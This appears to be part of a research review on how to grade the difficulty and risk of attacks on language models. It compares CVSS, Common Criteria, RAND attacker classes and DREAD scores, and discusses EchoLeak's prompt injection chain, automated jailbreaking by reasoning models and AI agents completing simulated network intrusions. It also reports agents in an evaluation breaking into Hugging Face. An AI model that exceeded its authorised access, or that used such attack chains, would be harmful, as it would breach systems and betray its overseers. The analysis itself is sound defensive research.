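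### What CVSS counts as an obstacle

The severity scores for the Triton and vLLM flaws came from version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) divides the difficulty of an attack more finely. (FIRST is the US non-profit organisation that maintains CVSS.) Three of its ratings matter most here:

- Attack complexity is high if the attacker has to get around a security measure or obtain a secret specific to the target. Otherwise it is low.
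- Attack requirements are present if success depends on conditions that exist for reasons other than security. The attacker may have to win a race between two processes, for example, or get onto the network path between the victim and the service.
- Privileges required are none, low (those of an ordinary user) or high (those of an administrator).

Two other ratings cover how close the attacker has to be and whether another person has to act. Version 3.1 had no separate rating for attack requirements. *CVSS V4.0*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), explains that the new version splits the old complexity rating because a single choice between low and high caused problems.

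Assessors rated complexity high for one of the Triton and vLLM attacks and low for the other, but under the new definitions both should probably be rated high. The vLLM attacker had to overcome the random placement of data in memory, which FIRST gives as an example of a security measure. The Triton attacker needed the name of a private memory region, which counts as a secret specific to the target.

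These ratings don't account for the attacker's skill. FIRST tells assessors to assume that the attacker knows the flaw perfectly and the target system well. An attack that works every time has low complexity even if only a few people could have devised it. FIRST also excludes the time and the number of attempts an attack takes. In effect, CVSS rates how hard the ThinkTrap attack is for someone who copies its prompt. This makes sense for ordinary software, where one expert can write an exploit that thousands of others run.

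Jailbreaks fit CVSS badly. If safety training counts as a security measure, every jailbreak has high complexity, even a role-play prompt copied from a forum. If it doesn't, a string that took 256,000 queries to compute could have low complexity. CVSS also has no rating for a prompt that works one time in five.

### Three scores for one prompt injection

MITRE's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024) records a direct prompt injection in the EmailGPT service. Anyone with access to the service could make it reveal its system prompt or follow other instructions. The security company Synopsys scored the flaw under both versions of CVSS, and Aqua Security's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024) reproduces a third score from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

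| Assessor and version | Attacker's position | Privileges | Serious harm to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys, 4.0 | Neighbouring network | Low | Confidentiality, and all aspects of connected systems | 8.5 |
| Synopsys, 3.1 | Neighbouring network | None | Confidentiality | 6.5 |
| NVD, 3.1 | Anywhere on the internet | None | Confidentiality and availability | 9.1 |

All three assessments rate the attack complexity as low, which matches the taxonomy's low grade for direct injection. They differ on almost everything else, and Synopsys gave different answers on privileges within the same record. Under version 3.1, moving the attacker from a neighbouring network to the internet raises the score from 6.5 to 7.5. Adding serious harm to availability raises it to 9.1, although the description of the flaw doesn't mention interruption to the service.

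The two scores for EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, also differ because of the harm they include. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that Microsoft's 9.3 includes some harm to integrity and an effect beyond the vulnerable component. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists the 7.5, which includes neither. In both scores, the attack has low complexity and requires no privileges or user action.

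The low complexity rating is surprising for an attack that had to get past a classifier, a link filter and a list of approved sites. Under version 4.0, a rating of high would fit better, because all three were security measures. The victim also had to ask Copilot a question, which version 4.0 would probably count as passive user interaction.

A CVSS score usually covers only the base ratings, which describe the flaw itself. Rapid7 (2023) warns that this score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Organisations can adjust it for current threats and for their own systems. Microsoft's ratings for EchoLeak, for instance, also record that working exploit code was unproven and that an official fix existed. Under version 3.1, adjusting for these facts lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.1.

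### Points for effort

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Evaluators estimate the effort an attack requires by adding points for five factors, and the total is called the attack potential.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
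| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 is basic, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate, 20 to 24 high, and 25 or more beyond high. Knowledge of the product covers only what an attacker has to learn about it, such as the contents of a design document that the developer shares with few people. General expertise has its own row, whereas Zahid and colleagues' ratings do not clearly distinguish the two.

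The time includes finding the flaw, which CVSS leaves out, as well as exploiting it. This makes a large difference for EchoLeak. The table compares a skilled researcher, who is assumed to have needed two months to find and combine the flaws, with someone who already had the finished email before Microsoft fixed the problem.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Reusing the email |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 | 0 |
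| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 (enhanced-basic) | 3 (basic) |

Both columns assume that the attacker could work from public information and practise on their own copy of the service. The person reusing the email still gets 3 points for expertise because they would have to set up a server to receive the stolen data. A third month of research would bring the first total to 16, which is moderate. The result therefore depends on a guess about time, but readers who disagree can see which number to change. They can't do this with the taxonomy's medium grade for indirect prompting.

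Adding points also allows one factor to make up for another. An attack that takes a layman more than six months gets 19 points, nearly the same as one that takes an expert three months and specialised equipment (20 points). This may suit a smart card, which stays the same for years. But a provider can change a hosted model or its filters at any time, so an attacker who needs six months may find that the target has changed. An evaluator could account for this, and for the risk that the provider will ban the attacker's accounts, when scoring the window of opportunity.

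### Grading the attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) grades attackers instead of attacks. It covers the theft of a model's weight files and divides potential thieves into five classes of operational capacity (OC).

| Class | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
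| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-level institution, standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| OC5 | One of the most capable institutions, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues pair each class with a security level meant to stop it, so a developer can choose which class to defend against and then look up the defences. A university could similarly decide to protect its chatbot against OC2 and accept that it can't keep out a foreign intelligence agency.

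The classes describe the most an attacker can do, but a capable attacker may still choose an easy method. An OC5 institution can send a misleading email or use a password that someone left in public code, so a defender who expects a powerful opponent can't ignore attacks with a low grade.

RAND's scale shows that some high grades are less reassuring than they look. Zahid and colleagues give ransomware a high grade, but criminal groups of the OC3 type run it as a business. The scale also includes money, which the taxonomy omits. At one cent per exchange, the largest distillation campaign that Anthropic reported would have exceeded the OC3 budget, although collecting answers takes no exceptional skill. But each RAND class combines money, staff, time and experience, so a rich company with little hacking experience doesn't fit neatly into any class.

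### Hours and dollars

Another way to measure difficulty is to record how long skilled people take to break a system. The UK AI Security Institute did this with universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. Experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than 7 hours in the second. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

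None of the other scales would show this improvement. Both times are under a day, so they score zero in the Common Criteria table. CVSS excludes time, and in the taxonomy the grade depends on the type of jailbreak rather than the model. A 40-fold increase in work matters to a defender because it may discourage casual attackers and gives the provider longer to notice repeated attempts from one account.

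Hours are easy to compare only when the people and the task stay the same. The institute's experts had experience with earlier models and probably knew which approaches to try first. Results varied widely between people in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, so a novice might need far longer than 7 hours or never succeed. The institute's results also apply to only one kind of misuse, and a developer may protect a model much better against requests about biological weapons than against requests for its system prompt.

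Dollar costs have a similar problem. The $20 for recovering part of a model and the $60 for poisoning an image dataset leave out the researchers' salaries and the years they spent learning how to do it, so these figures are closer to the cost of repeating an attack than of inventing it.

### How DREAD scores the fifty attacks

Zahid and colleagues use DREAD to move from measuring difficulty to measuring risk. Security and education experts on their team gave each of the fifty attacks five ratings for its effect on a university or other educational institution. A rating of 0 means no damage or no affected users. The table summarises the rest of the rubric.

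| | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Non-sensitive data exposed | Biased or misleading output | Data breach or personal information disclosed | Operations disrupted, money lost or disinformation spread |
| Reproducibility | Extremely difficult or impossible | Several steps and in-depth inside knowledge | Several steps, no inside knowledge | One step, or no inside knowledge |
| Exploitability | Extremely difficult or impossible | Specialised skills or tools | Some skill, with available tools | Available tools, or no skill |
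| Affected users | One person | A group | Administrators or senior managers | Everyone |
| Discoverability | Difficult or impossible | In-depth knowledge or systematic prompting | Crafted instructions or some knowledge | Simple prompts, or trial and error |

The risk score is the average of the five ratings. Zahid and colleagues class four attacks as critical, each with a score of 9: direct injection, adversarial prompt, token smuggling and multi-step jailbreak. Another 32 are high (7 to 8.5), 14 are medium (5.5 to 6.5), and none are low.

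The absence of low risks is due more to the rubric than to universities. Zahid and colleagues never use the rating of 2.5 for reproducibility, exploitability or discoverability, presumably because a published attack is clearly possible. With all three rated 5 or more, an attack could average less than 4, the usual limit for a low risk, only if it did almost no damage and affected almost nobody. They also choose the highest possible rating for affected users when the number could vary, which raises the scores further.

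The scores in the damage column depend on the kind of harm, not its size, so a leak of every student's records gets 7.5, while a disruption to operations gets 10 even if it lasts only an hour. Zahid and colleagues rate the damage from direct injection as 5, the level for misleading output. That may be right for a chatbot that only answers questions about deadlines, but it is too low for an assistant that can send emails or change grades.

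### Counting ease of attack three times

In Zahid and colleagues' data, the ratings for reproducibility and exploitability have a correlation of 0.67 across the fifty attacks, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. This contradicts their claim that the five DREAD ratings are independent and uncorrelated.

The rubric makes this almost inevitable, because three of its ratings use the same criteria as the taxonomy's grades. Reproducibility depends on how many steps and how much inside knowledge an attack requires, exploitability depends on the skills and tools required, and discoverability also depends on knowledge. Reproducibility nearly duplicates the grade, with 12 of the 13 low-grade attacks rated 10 and 20 of the 22 high-grade attacks rated 5.

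If *S* is the average of these three ratings for ease and *H* is the average of damage and affected users, the risk score is

$$0.6\,S+0.4\,H.$$

Ease therefore makes up 60 per cent of the score. Averaging the published ratings by grade gives the following results.

| Grade | Attacks | Ease, *S* | Harm, *H* | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Medium | 15 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
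| High | 22 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |

The easiest attacks have the highest risk scores, even though they do the least harm. The risk score falls by 1.78 points from the low grade to the high grade. The difference in ease alone would lower it by 2.34 points, but the greater harm from high-grade attacks raises it by 0.56.

It is reasonable for risk to depend on ease, because more people can carry out an easy attack. But a university that looks up an attack's low difficulty grade and then its high risk score hasn't learned two separate things, because the risk score mostly reflects how easy the attack is.

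Eight attacks have the maximum rating for both damage and affected users: multi-step jailbreaks, content manipulation, model theft, denial of service, denial of wallet, supply chain attacks, remote code execution and ransomware. Only the multi-step jailbreak is rated critical. Five of the eight target infrastructure, although only 11 of all 50 attacks do. A university that addressed the four critical attacks first would work only on the model's input and leave most of the attacks that could shut it down until later.

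Averaging causes a further problem. An attack that did no damage to anyone but was as easy as possible would score

$$\frac{0+10+10+0+10}{5}=6,$$

which is higher than the 5.5 that Zahid and colleagues give a composite backdoor. Risk analysts often multiply likelihood by harm instead, so that a harmless attack scores zero. Calculating *S* × *H* / 10 from the same ratings puts the multi-step jailbreak first with 8.3. Denial of service and denial of wallet then tie for second place with direct injection, adversarial prompt and token smuggling, all at 7.5. Multiplying doesn't make the ratings any more accurate, but it does keep ease from compensating completely for a lack of harm.

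### How firm the risk levels are

Zahid and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and that other experts would probably choose different ones. They also expect scores to vary between institutions. Even a small difference could change an attack's risk level, because moving one rating by one step, such as from 7.5 to 10, changes the attack's average by 0.5. A change of that size in the right direction would move 29 of the fifty attacks to a different level: the ten at 8.5 and four at 9, on either side of the critical threshold, and the six at 6.5 and nine at 7, on either side of the high threshold.

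Some ratings also conflict with the taxonomy's own tables. The fine-tuned backdoor has the highest rating for required skills in the table of grades, but its exploitability is 10, the level for attacks that use available tools or need no skill. The square attack has a low grade but an exploitability of 5, the level for specialised methods. Power analysis has a high grade because it needs in-depth knowledge of the hardware, but its reproducibility is 7.5, the level for attacks that need no inside knowledge. Correcting the fine-tuned backdoor's exploitability to 5 would reduce its score from 7 to 6 and its risk from high to medium.

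### Other raters, other scales

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested whether vulnerability scores distinguish between attacks on language models at all. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven classes, and scored them with DREAD, CVSS, the OWASP Risk Rating and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). The OWASP Risk Rating combines ratings for likelihood and impact. SSVC uses a few multiple-choice questions to decide how urgently an organisation should respond.

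Scoring 56 attacks in four ways would have taken human experts months, so Mansour Bahar and Wazan used three language models to do it: GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI. They averaged the ratings for each factor, rounded the result and reviewed the models' reasoning themselves.

For the numerical ratings, they measured the spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation *σ* as a percentage of the mean *μ*:

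$$\mathrm{CV}=100\times\frac{\sigma}{\mu}.$$

The damage ratings for the eight extraction attacks, for example, were 9, 8, 9, 8, 8, 7, 8 and 7. Their mean is 8 and their standard deviation is about 0.7, so the coefficient of variation is roughly 9 per cent.

| Rating | Variation within a class of attacks |
|---|---|
| DREAD damage | Below 10% in five of the seven classes, 10.87% for model inference, 13.45% for evasion |
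| DREAD exploitability, affected users and discoverability | Around 10% |
| DREAD reproducibility | Uneven, with 17.64% for white-box jailbreaks and 21.06% for prompt injection |
| OWASP skill level | Below 10% in most classes |

The multiple-choice ratings varied little too. In CVSS, 55 of the 56 attacks came over a network, and attack complexity was the most informative factor. In SSVC, 53 attacks had a published proof of concept, so that question barely distinguished between them. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing systems are inadequate for attacks on language models.

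The results don't fully support this conclusion. Mansour Bahar and Wazan calculated the variation within each class, where eight attacks of the same type ought to have fairly similar scores. Low variation might also come from the raters. If the models tend to give moderately high ratings when unsure, averaging three of them and rounding would hide many of the differences the study was meant to detect. More variation wouldn't prove that a system worked, because random scores also vary a lot.

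The check on the raters was also weak. Mansour Bahar and Wazan compared the models' ratings with official ones for nine software flaws from 2014 to 2019, none of which was an attack on a language model. The models matched all the CVSS ratings for seven of the nine flaws, but may have seen those ratings in their training data. They matched all the SSVC ratings for only one flaw. Mansour Bahar and Wazan still describe the results as closely aligned and attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments.

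Some of the scores for attacks on language models look wrong as well. LiRA, a membership inference attack, gets 9 out of 10 for reproducibility, the highest of the eight inference attacks, even though it requires many reference models. The DREAD score printed for DE-COP, another inference attack, is 6.4, but its five ratings average 7.0, which would move it from medium to high.

For Zahid and colleagues, a high discoverability rating means that an attacker can easily find the weakness. Mansour Bahar and Wazan also seem to interpret discoverability differently. They describe backdoors, with ratings of 4 to 6, as difficult to detect and therefore more dangerous. But a low discoverability rating reduces the DREAD score, so an attack that defenders can't detect would appear less risky.

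The two sets of DREAD scores can be compared for a few similar attacks.

| Attack in the taxonomy | Score for education | Closest attack scored by the language models | Their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data extraction | 8.5 | The 2021 extraction attack on GPT-2 | 7.6 |
| Membership inference | 8.5 | LiRA | 7.4 |
| System prompt leakage | 7.0 | output2prompt | 6.8 |
| Composite backdoor | 5.5 | Composite backdoor attack | 7.0 |

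The scores for education span three points, while those from the language models span less than one. The composite backdoor is well below system prompt leakage in the education scores but slightly above it in the language models' scores. The setting may explain part of the disagreement, since only Zahid and colleagues rated the attacks for education. But the composite backdoor's ratings differ most on reproducibility (5 and 8), which shouldn't depend much on whether the victim is a university.

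Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest adding success rates to future scoring systems, including the chance that a jailbreak works after repeated attempts. They also recommend more levels for attack complexity and ratings that reflect the particular model and its training data. The 2025 draft of OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System combines a CVSS score with ratings for features of agents such as autonomy and memory. More detailed ratings could separate attacks better, but checking whether the highest-scoring attacks do the most harm would require records of real incidents.

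## What grading by sophistication leaves out

Incident records would help test the scores, but each grade would still describe a single attack by one person working unaided. Real attackers copy each other's work, use software that supplies skills they lack, and combine several attacks to reach one goal. A graded list also depends on which attacks researchers studied and how they named those attacks.

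### Finding an attack and copying it

Zahid and colleagues concede that ransomware-as-a-service lets criminals attack with much less skill, but they base their rating on attackers who work independently. Many other attacks in their taxonomy also take less skill to copy than to invent.

CatAttack (2025), one of the attacks that Iyer and colleagues review, uses three fixed pieces of text, unrelated to the question, to make reasoning models answer badly. The same three pieces worked on DeepSeek R1, o1 and o3-mini without adjustment. They tripled the error rate and made 42 per cent of queries exceed their token budget by more than half. The closest entry in the taxonomy is probably the decoy and distraction attack. Zahid and colleagues grade it medium because the attacker has to understand how a model decides what to pay attention to, but someone who pastes in published text doesn't need to understand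 that.

If finding an attack takes *D* hours and each use takes *r* hours, the average effort over *n* uses is

$$\frac{D}{n}+r.$$

A universal jailbreak took about seven hours of expert work on the more resistant of the two models the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested. If pasting such a jailbreak takes a minute, the average time per use, including the expert work, is 5.2 minutes over 100 uses and just over a minute over 10,000. A grade based on *D* describes only the first attacker, although later attackers will reach most of the victims.

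Zahid and colleagues have one entry for token-level jailbreaks and grade it high. The grade suits someone who runs a gradient search for a jailbreak string, but a person who copies a string that already works on the target needs almost no skill. Iyer and colleagues avoid this problem by listing methods of discovery separately from the attacks those methods produce. They list GCG, a gradient search of this kind, as a method of generating attacks, and classify the finished string by the defence it gets past.

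The best defence of a single grade is that copied attacks stop working once the flaw is fixed. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers before the public announcement, so nobody could read about the attack and resend the email. Where a provider can respond this quickly, the difficulty of discovery matters most because it determines how often new attacks appear. This argument is weaker for open models and for software that operators have to update themselves. An old model file stays vulnerable for as long as someone runs it. Separate grades for discovery and reuse would cover both cases, but the reuse grade would need a date because a fix can change it.

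### Software that supplies the skill

Copying requires an attack that already works, but automation can also produce new attacks for people who couldn't devise them. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tests whether one model can persuade another to act against its safety training.

Four reasoning models received instructions to jailbreak nine target models over ten turns of conversation. Each set of instructions contained one of 70 harmful requests, advice on handling refusals and suggested methods of persuasion. Each conversation opened with a simple greeting, and the attacking model then worked without human help. Three language models scored every answer from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. Two of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets, so they scored their own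 answers too.

The headline success rate is 97.14 per cent, meaning 68 of the 70 requests got a score of 5 at least once. Each request had 36 pairings of attacker and target, with ten answers in each, so it had 360 chances to get that score. The success rate for a single answer was far lower, ranging from 2.3 per cent for requests about drugs to 7.9 per cent for cybercrime.

Results also varied greatly between attacking models.

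| Attacking model | Requests that got a 5 from at least one target | Average score of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 70 | 1.85 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 of 70 | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 of 70 | 0.55 |

Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target or confused its own role with the target's. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue after identifying the jailbreak as successful. Results depended just as much on the target. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to two of the 70 requests, compared with 43 for GPT-4o and 63 for DeepSeek-V3.

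Hagendorff and colleagues ran two control experiments. When they put the harmful requests to the targets directly, the average score was below 0.6 for every model, so the conversation did raise the scores. They then used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on a random subset of the requests. Only four of 900 answers scored 5, and they conclude that reasoning ability is essential. This is doubtful, because DeepSeek-V3's average score was 0.89, higher than that of Qwen3, which is a reasoning model. Reasoning may help an attacker, but Qwen3's lower score shows that it isn't enough.

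Their claim that the method makes jailbreaking accessible to non-experts is only partly true, because the attacking models failed when their instructions contained just a brief order to jailbreak the target. Hagendorff and colleagues refined the full instructions through extensive testing and have not published them. The models mostly used methods the instructions suggested, such as flattery (in 85 per cent of their messages) and educational framing (69 per cent). Much of the skill therefore came from the researchers. But they needed to write the instructions only once, and anyone who obtained a copy could use them for any request.

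The taxonomy grades a multi-step jailbreak as medium, but with a capable attacking model and good instructions it would be closer to low. In a small test by Hagendorff and colleagues, a simple defence did well. They added a reminder to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had moved towards harm, and only five of 900 messages from DeepSeek-R1 then succeeded. They did not test whether the reminder made the targets less helpful, or whether an attacker who knew about it could get around it, as Nasr and colleagues did with other prompt-based defences. The target models date from 2024 and 2025, so the success rates are a poor guide to how current models would do.

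Automation can also supply the skills for attacks on infrastructure. AISI tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a chain of 32 steps in which an agent must explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and copy data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

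AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete success, in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview finished the chain in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The following month, AISI reported that a newer version had finished it in six of ten. In three of ten attempts, the newer version also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, which no model had done before. GPT-5.5 finished the company network attack in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for complete success by two developers' models.

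Computing power can partly replace skill in these tests. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It finds that performance rises with the logarithm of the computing power spent on an attempt. If *C* is the number of tokens used, the average number of completed steps is roughly

$$a+b\log_{10}C,$$

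where *a* and *b* depend on the model. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens therefore adds about as many steps as going from 1 million to 10 million. AISI saw no plateau over the range it tested, although the formula must fail at some point because the attack has only 32 steps. An attacker with money can buy further progress, but each extra step costs more than the last.

These simulations are easier than a real attack because the agent starts with access to the network, faces no defenders, and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying it had explicitly directed the model to attack. In Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI cautions that the results don't show how models would perform against defended company systems.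 The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* (2026) also warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use.

AI agents have carried out at least one successful attack outside simulated networks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. The taxonomy's grades don't cover attackers like these because Zahid and colleagues excluded attacks launched with language models from their review.

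A defender of the taxonomy could reply that an attack requires the same skill even when a machine supplies it. The grades can coherently be read as measuring that skill, but a university deciding what to protect would also need a separate estimate of who can now carry out the attack.

Automation also removes some obstacles faster than others. A model can write exploit code or persuasive prompts, but it can't give an outsider a probe on a data centre's power supply or access to a developer's training pipeline. Attacks graded highly because they require access are therefore likely to keep their grades longer than those that require expertise. The taxonomy's ratings don't separate the two, so readers have to work out which one accounts for each attack's grade.

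### Attacks with several steps and several targets

The Last Ones is hard partly because the attacker has to complete every step. Many attacks on language model systems are also chains of steps, and the steps can fall on both sides of the taxonomy's division, as EchoLeak's do. The table matches each of EchoLeak's steps to the nearest entry, using the ordinary meaning of request forgery.

| Step in EchoLeak | What the step gets past | Nearest entry and grade |
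|---|---|---|
| Send an email that Copilot will retrieve | The model | Indirect prompting, medium |
| Word it like a normal business request | The injection classifier | Obfuscation, low |
| Write the link in a less common format | The filter on Copilot's answers | No entry |
| Send the data through an approved service | The list of allowed sites | Server-side request forgery, high |

The whole attack could be low, medium or high, depending on which row a reader chooses. Combining the grades would not solve the problem, because different kinds of difficulty add up in different ways. If step *i* needs skill *sᵢ*, takes time *tᵢ* and succeeds with probability *pᵢ* once the earlier steps have worked, then for the whole chain

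$$\text{skill}=\max_i s_i,\qquad \text{time}=\sum_i t_i,\qquad \text{chance of success}=\prod_i p_i.$$

A chain of steps can be difficult even if none of the steps is. Four steps that each work 80 per cent of the time succeed together only 41 per cent of the time. To finish a 32-step chain in six of ten attempts, an agent has to complete each step about 98.4 per cent of the time.

An attacker can also choose between chains. For a defender, the skill needed to reach a particular goal is that of the easiest route:

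$$\min_{\text{routes}}\;\max_{\text{steps}}\;s.$$

For example, an attacker might be able to reach a university's student records either by breaking out of a sandbox or through an assistant that holds the database password. Breaking out of the sandbox would still be graded as highly sophisticated, but that grade doesn't show how safe the records are, because the attacker could take the easier route through the assistant.

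Agents create many such routes because they connect a model to other software. A connector lets an agent read email or files, and a tool lets it act on what it reads. Memory lets an instruction planted in one conversation affect a later one. Zahid and colleagues could cover little of this because their search ended in 2024. Iyer and colleagues found attacks in 863 papers, of which 624 (72 per cent) appeared after that. In their collection, hijacking of systems and tools grew from 5 per cent of distinct attacks in late 2023 to 16 per cent in the first half of 2026.

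A survey of agentic AI by Kim and others (2026) reviews 128 papers. Iyer and colleagues describe it as a grid that combines six attack vectors with risks to confidentiality, integrity and availability. It covers threats such as tool poisoning, where an attacker tampers with a tool the agent relies on, and manipulation of an agent's memory. It mostly leaves out direct attacks on models that don't act as agents, such as ordinary jailbreaks.

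Villa and colleagues describe an attacker by a set of capabilities rather than a single level. The attacker may be able to see the model, insert text during training, or insert text when the model answers, and can have several of these abilities at once. This suits combined attacks better than assigning one target and one grade, but it doesn't show how hard each capability was to obtain.

MITRE ATLAS adds the order of events. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as initial access or exfiltration (getting data out). Its case studies describe an incident as a sequence of techniques. In these terms, EchoLeak gains initial access through an email, collects internal documents and then exfiltrates data through a picture link. ATLAS doesn't grade sophistication, but an analyst could grade each step to see where an attacker would need the most help.

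Grading each attack separately is still useful when attacks are chained, because a defender usually needs to block only one step. EchoLeak would have failed if any one of Microsoft's three protections had worked as intended. A university could use the taxonomy to find the steps that take the least skill and strengthen its defenses against those first. It would first have to map the connections in its own systems, since two applications built on the same model can offer attackers entirely different routes.

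### Attacks that nobody tests and names that nobody agrees on

A defender can grade only the attacks on the list, and can check the grades only against tests that exist. Iyer and colleagues examined both problems in May 2026. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract every named attack from 932 papers in a database of research on language model security. This produced 6,366 mentions, which they reduced to 2,521 distinct attacks by merging duplicates and alternative names. They sorted these into types and added 106 types that appear in none of the papers, for a total of 507. The added types came from other security literature or the team's own reasoning about possible threats.

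They then placed the 507 types in a grid of four targets and six techniques. Each technique corresponds to the defence it gets around. Obfuscation, for example, includes attacks that would fail if the model could decode every disguise. The table gives the number of types in each cell and marks with a dagger those covered by at least one of three main benchmarks.

| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio and video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
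|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | 78 † | 108 † | 125 † | 53 † | 0 | 13 |
| Systems and tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 † | 0 |
| Private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 † | 13 |
| Availability | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench tests jailbreaks, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test indirect injections against agents. Together, the three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or 25 per cent. Iyer and colleagues call this an upper limit because HarmBench only partly covers two of the six. Three more jailbreak benchmarks cover no additional cells.

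None of the six benchmarks tests attacks on availability. They measure whether answers are harmful, but an attack on availability can succeed while every answer is correct. ThinkTrap, for example, reduced a service to 1 per cent of its capacity with five requests a minute. A benchmark would have to record tokens, delay, cost and the number of users served to detect such an attack. Without such a benchmark, the medium grades for denial of service and denial of wallet come from separate studies with different models and conditions, so they are hard to compare with the grades for jailbreaks.

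The figure of 25 per cent treats every cell as equally important. The benchmarks cover about 80 per cent of attack types, because researchers have studied and tested the same few areas most heavily. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because a cell may contain few types due to a lack of research rather than a lack of danger. That is fair, but neither percentage measures how often real attackers use each technique.

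The grid also has some inconsistencies. Iyer and colleagues list no attack types in the cell for stealing private information through indirect injection and call it a gap in the literature, yet they count two benchmarks as covering it. EchoLeak, described in 2025, belongs in that cell. Iyer and colleagues also write that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, and only HarmBench shares none with the others.

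Inconsistent naming makes this research harder to review. GCG appears under 29 names in 376 papers, and AutoDAN, another automated jailbreak, under 11 names in 259. A keyword search can therefore miss papers, and a reviewer may count one attack twice. Other labels are too broad. One of the 507 types, adversarial changes to images, covers 126 separate attacks, which may differ widely in difficulty.

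Iyer and colleagues had human reviewers check a sample of 200 classifications, and the reviewers accepted 92 per cent. In 13 papers that an expert read closely, Gemini had found 76 of 85 attacks and missed mainly the less famous ones. The collection of papers was less complete. It contained only eight of the 26 relevant attack papers cited by Kim and others, although all the techniques in the other 18 were represented through papers that cite them.

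The grid also covers only attacks on a model in use. Iyer and colleagues found 414 types of training-time attack but left them out, so poisoning and backdoors are missing. Zahid and colleagues include both, along with conventional attacks on infrastructure. Comparing 507 types with 50 therefore exaggerates how much the smaller taxonomy leaves out. Iyer and colleagues all work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products and could benefit if customers worry about untested attacks. They have released their data and code, so others can check the counts.

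A longer list would not necessarily produce better grades. When two experts independently classified 115 attacks, they agreed on the cell of the grid for 86 per cent of them but on the exact type for only 70 per cent. A second language model agreed with Gemini on the target for 94.5 per cent of attacks and on the exact type for 63 per cent. Zahid and colleagues' fifty entries hide many differences in difficulty, but dividing them more finely would leave more room for disagreement about where an attack belongs before anyone graded it.
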